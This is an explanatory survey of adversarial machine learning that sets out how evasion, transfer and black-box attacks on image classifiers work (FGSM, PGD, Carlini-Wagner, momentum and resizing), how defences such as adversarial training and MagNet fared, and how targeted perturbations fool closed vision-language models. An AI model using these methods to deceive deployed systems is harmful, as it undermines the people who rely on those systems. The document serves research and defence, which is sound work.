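# Adversarial machine learning in 2017 and 2018: transfer, black-box, poisoning and detector attacks

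## What is an attack on a machine learning model, and what was known before 2017?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can make machine learning systems fail on purpose, and how to build systems that resist such attempts. In the best-known example, someone slightly changes the pixels of a photograph that a program had labelled correctly. The program then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. In 2017 and 2018 researchers widened the subject by attacking models they could not look inside, tampering with training data, and breaking most of the defences that others had proposed. Most of the definitions and algorithms they used existed by the middle of 2017, and some of the ideas go back to the spam filters of 2004.

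### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a neural network that classifies images, the input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each colour. The network passes this list through layers of arithmetic, and training sets the numbers used in those layers, called the weights θ. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability.

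Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number, such as a weight or a pixel value, increases slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction opposite the gradient, which lowers the loss. Many attacks are variations on a method in which the attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the pixels instead, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the loss.

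Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet is a far larger collection of full-size photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, usually by a change that a person would not notice. No formula captures "would not notice", so researchers use a distance between the original and the altered image and put a limit on it, the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances in common use:

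- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and no value by more.

These distances can disagree badly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03, an L0 distance of all 1,024 pixels, and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, an L0 distance of 1, and an L2 distance of about 1.73. A faint grain over the whole picture and a single bright speck are therefore almost the same size of change by L2. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and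 they attack under all three because earlier work had used all three.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so on ImageNet it may only change the prediction from one breed of dog to another. A targeted attack is harder because the model must give a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

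A claim that a model is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. This description is called a threat model.

An attacker may want to slip one malicious file past a filter that otherwise keeps working, make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off, or extract private information about the model or its users. The attacker's goal also includes the choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack.

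Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the target: the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. This is the worst case for the defender. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, typically the features and the type of model, and can gather similar data to train a surrogate model on which to develop the attack. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli think that calling this last setting "zero knowledge" is an exaggeration. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and anyone who knows that it sorts animals has a fair idea of its training data.

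An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters the data the model learns from. Poisoning takes much more computation, because the attacker has to work out what the model will become after training on the tampered data. Some poisoning attacks reduce the model's accuracy in general, while others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern. The kind of data also limits what an attacker can change. Someone who edits a malicious program has to keep it malicious, and someone who edits a PDF can easily add objects but can hardly remove them without corrupting the file.

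### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli trace the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, when it dealt with email. A workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments took place in 2007, and the annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security had reached its tenth edition by 2017. Many papers of the time still dated the field from 2014, when news spread that deep networks misclassify slightly altered images. Biggio and Roli call this starting date the field's primary misconception.

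In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Their classifier was naive Bayes, which in effect adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn. Changes can reduce a spammer's gain because an email too garbled to sell the product earns nothing. The researchers assumed that each side knows all the other's costs and settings, but admitted this was unlikely in practice.

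Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, dropped that assumption. They trained two kinds of filter on Hotmail messages that users had labelled, then padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because real spammers had already overused that trick. Words common in news articles or ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. Without any feedback from the filter, adding 150 or fewer of them got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them, 30 words were enough, which gave an early measurement of how much seeing a model's outputs helps an attacker.

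Both attacks relied on the filters being linear, meaning that they computed weighted sums. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online since 2017), gave a method for any classifier whose score has a gradient. The method starts from a malicious sample and takes small steps that lower the "malicious" score. Whenever a step takes the sample beyond the permitted distance, the method moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. They turned a handwritten 3 into an image that a classifier labeled as a 7, and then tried PDF files, which the detector judged by counting certain keywords. Since attackers can add keywords but not easily remove them, the method could only raise counts. A linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attackers had only a surrogate trained on 100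 samples.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust in these tests, but the result was misleading. Their scores were almost flat around many malicious samples, so the gradient gave no direction and the search stopped where it began. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the sample towards known legitimate files, which allowed the search to continue.

A group mostly at Google and New York University found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what neural networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and expected it to be a visible change to the object or its background. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest r, by L2 distance, such that the model assigns the altered image x + r to a chosen label and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They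 solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The image classifier AlexNet labelled one set of photographs correctly before they were altered, and labelled all of them "ostrich" afterwards.

On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the network right about half the time (51%), while deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as strong made it wrong every time. So the networks were very fragile in only a few directions, and an optimiser could find them. Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs "adversarial examples" and noticed that an example made for one network often fooled another. The two discoveries were independent, but only this one led to a rush of papers. By December 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than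 150 in two years on a single preprint server.

### Many small changes, one large effect

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an invisible change to an input can alter a deep network's output because the network is too linear and its input has very many dimensions. Earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

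Consider a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker may shift each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to shift every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Every shift then pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score moves by ε × m × n. Take a CIFAR-10-sized input, so that n = 3,072, with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255:

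0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Each input changes the score by only about 0.0003, but together these changes can flip the label. Suppose the model has two classes and converts its score into a probability with the logistic function. A picture with a score of 0.5 has a 62% probability of belonging to the first class. The shift lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the model assigns the picture to the second class. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, they would typically move the score by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less than the shift of 0.96 above. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so large images are more vulnerable than small ones if the weights stay the same size.

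For a neural network, whose score is not a plain weighted sum, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient at the original image in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The attack needs one gradient computation, whereas the L-BFGS search needs many. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. This perturbation is large, but MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and people can still read the digits easily.

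The method works, but that doesn't prove the linear explanation behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. Many networks are exactly linear inside small regions of the input space and bend at the borders between regions, so if the explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should share a region, but they did not. A line in the fast-gradient direction also crossed markedly more borders than a line in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, had measured the target class's logit along the path from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that it rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. The strict version of the linear explanation fails for deep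 networks, but both tests are consistent with a looser version, in which small changes to the input add up roughly as they would in a weighted sum.

### Stronger attacks: PGD and Carlini-Wagner

One large step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. The natural repair is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the field's standard test under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

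xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which sets any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. The search starts from a random point within the budget. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2, enough to reach the edge of the budget and then move along it. Biggio and colleagues had stepped and projected in the same way in 2013, but Mądry and colleagues added evidence for relying on the procedure. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended in many different places with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This remains a conjecture, and their runs could not rule out rare points with much higher loss.

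PGD fixes a budget and makes the loss as high as it can. The Carlini-Wagner attack works the other way round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Its L2 form is

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the logits. The function f compares the target's logit with the highest of the others and stops falling once the target leads by κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attack tries several values to find a good one. The tanh keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the search can change w freely.

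Much of the attack's strength comes from using a loss based on logits instead of cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the loss f and found that cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, did worst. Its slope is tiny around an image that the model classifies confidently and hundreds of thousands of times steeper near the adversarial example, so no single weight c works for the whole search.

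They aimed the attack at defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the low rate had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks. The same thing had happened in malware detection. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried their best evasion strategy against a nonlinear PDF detector, found that it succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files, and suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, and a gradient attack soon evaded the detector.

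### Adversarial training

The main idea for a defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. This idea is nearly as old as the field. Biggio and Roli point out that Dalvi and colleagues had already retrained their spam filter on simulated attacks. Szegedy and colleagues added to the training data a pool of adversarial examples that they kept refreshing. Goodfellow and colleagues had an attack that needed much less computation, and they gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its fast-gradient version. Their MNIST network's error on fast-gradient images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

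Mądry and colleagues put the idea into one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ with the highest loss for each training image. The minimisation outside is ordinary training on the changed images. The quality of the defence therefore depends on the quality of the attack. Networks trained with the one-step method and a large budget learned to handle that method's narrow set of examples but had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked better, but it requires several extra gradient computations for every update and a large network. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

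The formula also covers only changes within the stated budget, which has to be limited. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by a little more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

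## Why does an attack built on one model fool another?

An attacker needs the target model's gradient to run an attack such as PGD, but the owner of a commercial classifier usually keeps its weights private. Attackers usually get around this by making adversarial examples for a surrogate model and sending them to the target, hoping they transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that adversarial examples often transfer, but until late 2016 most of the evidence came from small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

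### Wrong labels transfer more easily than chosen ones

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured transfer between five ImageNet classifiers: GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They picked 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, altered each one to fool a single network, and tested the result on the other four. They reported the size of each change as its root mean square deviation, roughly the typical shift in a pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale.

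Untargeted attacks transferred well. At a deviation of about 23, the other networks labeled only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. Sharing a design with the target made little difference. Images built on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 83% of the time, compared with 79% and 82% for images built on the two other ResNets. But these changes were large, since an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a deviation of at most 8. Changes with a deviation below 2 fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly.

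For the targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues chose a label for each photograph that had nothing to do with its content. The surrogate gave the chosen label every time, and the other networks gave it at most 4% of the time. Larger changes did not help. What did help was attacking several networks at once:

minimise over x′: −log( α₁J₁(x′) + … + αₖJₖ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

Here Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that network i assigns to the chosen label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d is the distance from the original image. The first term falls as the average probability of the chosen label rises. In practice the researchers set λ to zero and used the search's step size to control how much the image changed.

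They ran this attack on four of the networks and tested the images on the fifth. GoogLeNet now gave the chosen label for 11% of the images, VGG-16 for 24%, and the ResNets for 38% to 46%. When a ResNet was the target, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, which may explain part of the higher rate. Untargeted attacks on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes than before (a deviation of about 17).

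The images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial online image classification service. Liu and colleagues did not know its model or its training data, and its labels were different from ImageNet's. Most of the untargeted images misled the service. Among the targeted images, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 57% of those built on VGG-16 and 76% of those built on an ensemble. It gave labels close to the chosen target to only 2% and 18%, respectively. For example, it labeled a picture of rose hips, altered to be classified as a stupa (a Buddhist monument), as "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged such matches by eye, so the 18% is a rougher figure than the rates between ImageNet networks.

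### Momentum and random resizing

An attack that takes many small steps works better than the one-step fast gradient sign method on the model used to build it (the surrogate), but often works less well on other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared this to underfitting and overfitting in training. The one-step attack underfits the surrogate because it relies on a crude linear approximation of the loss over a large step. The many-step attack overfits because its greedy steps lead to small peaks that exist only in the surrogate's loss.

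Their remedy came from the training of neural networks, where an optimiser with momentum keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so the total change to the image never exceeds the budget. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. A value of 1, which adds up all the gradients so far, worked best. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 5, then −2, then 4. A plain iterated attack moves the pixel up, down and up. With momentum and μ = 1, the totals are 5, 3 and 7, so the pixel moves up every time.

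Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps for the iterated attacks, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. The fast gradient method fooled a newer network, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time, and the plain iterated attack fooled it 22.8% of the time. Adding momentum to the iterated attack raised its rate to 48.8%, and it still fooled the surrogate every time. With more steps, the plain attack transferred worse, while the momentum attack kept its rate. Successive steps also had more similar directions with momentum, which fits the account of small peaks. They also mention a simpler possible explanation. Pixels that keep changing in the same direction end up further from their original values, so the L2 distance grows within the same L-infinity budget, and that alone may help transfer.

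They also combined several surrogates by averaging the networks' logits before the softmax, whereas Liu and colleagues had averaged the probabilities. With three surrogates, the momentum attack fooled a held-out Inception v3 87.9% of the time using averaged logits and 83.3% using averaged probabilities.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, treated the same overfitting with a different tool. People who train image classifiers often resize, crop or rotate the training pictures at random so that the network does not memorise them. Xie and colleagues did this to the picture under attack:

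xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(T(xₖ; p), y)) )

With probability p, the function T enlarges the 299×299 image to a random size below 330×330, then pads it with zeros to 330×330, placing it at random within the frame. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The attack computes the gradient through this transformation but applies the step to the original image, and "clip" keeps the result within the budget. This procedure does little to reinforce a perturbation that works only at one exact size and position. Random resizing and padding started out as a defence.

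The table gives the success rates that Xie and colleagues measured for untargeted attacks built on Inception v3, with 5,000 images and a budget of 15/255. The last column gives the results for a network defended with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, one step | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
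| Iterated | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Iterated, with resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| Iterated, with both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

The two methods work better together than separately, but attacks built on a single surrogate rarely fooled the defended network. With six surrogates, two of which had the same kind of defence, the plain iterated attack fooled it 8.8% of the time and the combined attack 39.4%.

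Targeted attacks remained weak even when Dong and colleagues used six surrogate models and tripled the perturbation limit to 48/255. Undefended networks gave the attacker's chosen label for only 11.4% to 17.6% of the images, and defended networks did so for less than 1%.

### Training on other models' attacks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the defence in that last column because ordinary adversarial training had gone wrong on ImageNet. To save computation, an earlier group at Google had trained Inception v3 against a one-step attack. The network then resisted one-step attacks. Iterated attacks could beat it but rarely transferred, so the group concluded that an attacker without access to the weights would have little success.

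Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network can lower its loss on one-step attacks without becoming robust. Its loss can instead curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the attack fails because its gradient is misleading, even though damaging perturbations still exist nearby.

Transferred attacks showed that the defended network's gradient was misleading. A one-step attack using that gradient caused errors on 26.6% of images, while perturbations from an undefended Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%, even though a model's own gradient is normally the best guide to its weaknesses. The error rose to 64.8% when the attack first took a random step of half the budget, to leave the sharply curved region around the image, and then followed the defended network's gradient. An attack with two gradient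 steps reached only 58.3%, so near the original image a random step worked better than following the gradient.

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on attacks it cannot influence. Half the images in each training batch are adversarial examples, and their source switches at random between the network in training and a few fixed networks trained beforehand. The network cannot weaken the fixed networks' attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify the resulting images correctly.

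To test the result, Tramèr and colleagues transferred several kinds of attack from networks not used in the training and recorded the highest error any of them caused. For Inception-ResNet v2 it was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after the ensemble version. Error on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. An attacker who had the weights could still defeat the network with an iterated attack. Their theoretical guarantee covers future attacks only if these are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

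Stronger attacks soon followed. In a test from the 2022 paper *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, a momentum attack built on four undefended networks fooled three networks defended by ensemble adversarial training between 86.6% and 91.3% of the time.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017 Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers have little reason to look for weak points in their own defences, so the organisers wanted independent teams to test them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that teams submitted programs for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images and gave the resulting images to every defence. For each batch of 100 images,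 they chose the maximum change per pixel at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. An attack had 500 seconds to process each batch, and attackers could not query the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

A team from Tsinghua University that included Dong won all three tracks. Its momentum attack on eight surrogates fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' fast gradient baseline. Its targeted attack scored 40.2%, but this is poor evidence that targeted examples transfer. The team had seen no targeted transfer in its own tests, so it directly attacked several widely used public models, which many defenders had presumably built on.

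*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the team's defence, a second neural network that estimates the perturbation and subtracts it before classification. This denoiser learned to reproduce the features that the classifier's upper layers compute from the clean image, whereas such denoisers normally learn to reproduce the image's pixels. The team trained it on 14 kinds of attack, made one denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the four sets of logits.

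This defence classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those from the most effective attack against it. The best worst-case result was 53.6%, from the 24th-placed entry, which altered each image at random before passing it to the network of Tramèr and colleagues. The worst case matters more for security than the average because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

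That network's history also shows that a good score could depend heavily on secrecy. It came first among 70 defences in the first development round, with 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then published its weights, and many teams used it in their defences or attacked it directly. In the final round it scored 77.3% on average and 1.9% against the most effective attack on it. Attacks had also improved by then, so publication cannot explain the whole drop. Still, many of the final attacks were "black-box" only in a loose sense, because the attackers had the weights of the main network used in the defences they faced.

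Xie and colleagues later rebuilt the top three defences and attacked them and three public baseline models. Adding resizing to the winning momentum attack raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%. The baselines inflate both averages because all three were among the attack's surrogates. Against the three defences alone, the average rose from about 36% to 51%. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, came against a defence that relied on random resizing and padding. Against the winning denoiser, the rate rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%.

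### Shared directions and shared features

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer with their linear account of adversarial examples. They argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that aligns with one model's weights should also align with another's. Liu and colleagues checked this on ImageNet networks and found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular. But when they took a plane through one image and plotted the region where each network gave the right label, the borders of the regions nearly coincided. Every network began to make mistakes a short distance along VGG-16's gradient.

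The plots also suggested why single-step targeted attacks fail. For any network, the plane contained at most 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so attackers searching there could not reach most targets however far they moved the image. Inside the region that VGG-16 labelled correctly, there was a small hole where it gave a wrong label and the other networks did not. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which is the kind of overfitting Dong and colleagues meant. However, these plots cover only one photograph.

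*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts the separate directions that lead to a mistake by looking for perturbations at right angles to each other that each raise the loss enough. If each must achieve at least a share α of the increase from a gradient step of the same length, there can be at most 1/α² of them, because by Pythagoras the squares of the shares cannot add up to more than 1. For example, if a fifth of the gradient step's effect is enough to cause a mistake, there can be up to 25 such directions.

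On two simple MNIST networks, with an L2 budget of 5, an average of about 44 such directions per digit fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. So the mistakes fill a region with many dimensions, much of which is common to both models. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, where about 2 of about 15 directions transferred. An L2 budget of 5 is also generous for MNIST, equal to shifting every pixel by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

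In an adversarial direction, the average distance from a digit to the first network's decision border was 1.64, and the second network's border lay 0.32 from the first. When the second network had been adversarially trained, this gap was 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 easily covers both distances, so the defence had moved the border too little to stop transfer.

Some of this agreement comes from the data, because many accurate models will use a direction that separates the classes. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each test digit along the difference between them, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

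Two accurate but fragile models need not share adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They marked two central pixels of each digit so that their values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model cannot use this mark because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values to tell the digits apart. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one had no effect on the other. Transfer therefore depends on the models having learned similar features. They left open whether any natural data set separates models in this way.

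Later evidence for a small shared region is mixed. *PubDef* (2023) tested whether a few directions account for most of the perturbations from 264 transfer attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 images. It found some sign of this for attacks built on robustly trained models.

### The size and alignment of gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the question into a formula. They define transferability as the target's loss on an example made for the surrogate. Suppose the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss is close to linear over that distance. Then

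increase in target's loss ≈ ε · S · R

S is the length of the target's gradient, and R is the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. With full knowledge of the target, R equals 1, so εS is the most an attack can raise the loss under this approximation. If ε = 1 and S = 2, a white-box attack raises the loss by 2, and an attack from a surrogate with R = 0.3 raises it by 0.6.

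S depends only on the target, so some models are easier to attack from any surrogate. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier, for example by penalising large weights more or less heavily. The simpler versions had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. R measures how well a surrogate suits a target. A third quantity, V, measures how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when one retrains the surrogate on fresh data of the same kind. V is not in the formula, but if it is high, the peak in the loss that an attack finds may be an accident of one training run. Simpler models tend to have lower V and to be better surrogates. The analysis also applies to poisoning attacks, and Demontis and colleagues supported it with experiments on digits, Android malware and faces.

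Attacks transfer on ImageNet even though the gradients are nearly perpendicular, while on this account R close to 0 should mean almost no transfer. Larger perturbations may explain the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues could fool a surrogate with a deviation below 2, but used about 23 for transfer. If R were 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees, a transferred step would have a tenth of the white-box effect, and a step more than ten times as long would make up for that. This argument is rough because a linear approximation is doubtful over such distances.

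V helps explain momentum and resizing, which both keep an attack from settling on a peak peculiar to one surrogate. But *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random resizing, long treated as helpful with any surrogate, makes transfer worse when the surrogate is a robust model. Robust models tend to have smoother losses, with fewer accidental peaks to avoid, which would explain why resizing stops helping but not why it does harm.

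### Closed vision-language models

Many models now used to interpret images are language models with a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, called features, which the language model takes as input. The weights of the leading commercial models are secret, but many vision-language models use separately trained encoders such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. Attackers can download open encoders and use them as surrogates, so they don't have to train a copy by querying the target.

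Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use an ensemble of such encoders for targeted attacks. A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker chooses a target picture and changes the source picture until the encoders give both similar features:

minimise over δ within the budget: ω₁D₁(x + δ, x_target) + … + ωₘDₘ(x + δ, x_target)

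Dᵢ measures how far apart the two pictures are for encoder i, and ωᵢ is that encoder's weight, which the attack adjusts as it runs. Earlier attacks mostly compared one summary vector for each whole picture, but Jia and colleagues also compare parts. Each encoder divides a picture into patches and computes features for each patch. The attack groups similar patches and matches the groups in one picture with those in the other using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the matching with the smallest total difference. Standard optimal transport has to match every group, even one with no real counterpart. Forced matches can pull the attack towards similarities that exist in only one encoder, so Jia and colleagues loosen the requirement for groups that match badly.

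At each step the attack also randomly varies the picture's brightness and colour balance, which applies the idea behind Xie and colleagues' resizing to lighting. The attack still searches for a perturbation that does not depend on the details of any one surrogate.

Jia and colleagues show examples in which commercial models, asked to "Describe this image", describe something close to the target picture while a person still sees the source. Whether a free description fits the target is a judgement about meaning, as it was with Clarifai's labels, so success rates depend on how strict the judge is. They report that their method beats earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models. They also say that earlier targeted attacks had limited success against advanced closed models, whose encoders and training can differ greatly from those of any open surrogate.

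## How much does partial knowledge of the target help an attacker?

Researchers in 2017 and 2018 described many attackers as grey-box, but they used the word for quite different kinds of partial knowledge:

| The attacker knows | The attacker lacks | Usual attack |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | The weights | Train a surrogate of the same design |
| The training data | The architecture and weights | Train a surrogate of some other design on the same data |
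| The classifier, and how its defence works | The weights of the defence | Train copies of the defence |
| The public model that the owner fine-tuned | The finished model and the data used for fine-tuning | Imitate features inside the public model |

A defence that works in one of these situations may fail in another, so a claim of grey-box security means little without a description of what the attacker lacks.

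### Secret autoencoders

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assumed an attacker who has all of the classifier's weights but not those of the defence. Their defence uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a simpler internal representation. Meng and Chen trained them only on ordinary images, so they should reproduce ordinary images well and others badly. A detector measures the reconstruction error

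E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

and rejects the input if the error is above a threshold. On MNIST they set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of ordinary images. If the input passes, a second autoencoder, the reformer, replaces x with its own reconstruction and hands that to the classifier. The detector is meant to catch large perturbations and the reformer to remove small ones. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x and for AE(x), which should differ more when x is adversarial.

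MagNet worked well against attacks built on the classifier alone. Meng and Chen reported that it either rejected or correctly classified at least 92% of the adversarial examples from each of ten attacks on MNIST, and at least 76% on CIFAR-10. MagNet reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

An attacker who also had the reformer's weights could fool MagNet every time. Meng and Chen thought it would be very difficult to stop such an attacker, and borrowed an idea from cryptography, where the method can be public as long as the key is secret. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that penalised similarity between them, and picked one at random as the reformer. On Carlini-Wagner examples built against one autoencoder, accuracy was almost zero if MagNet picked the same one and over 90% if it picked another. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%,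 roughly what one would expect if the attack worked one time in eight.

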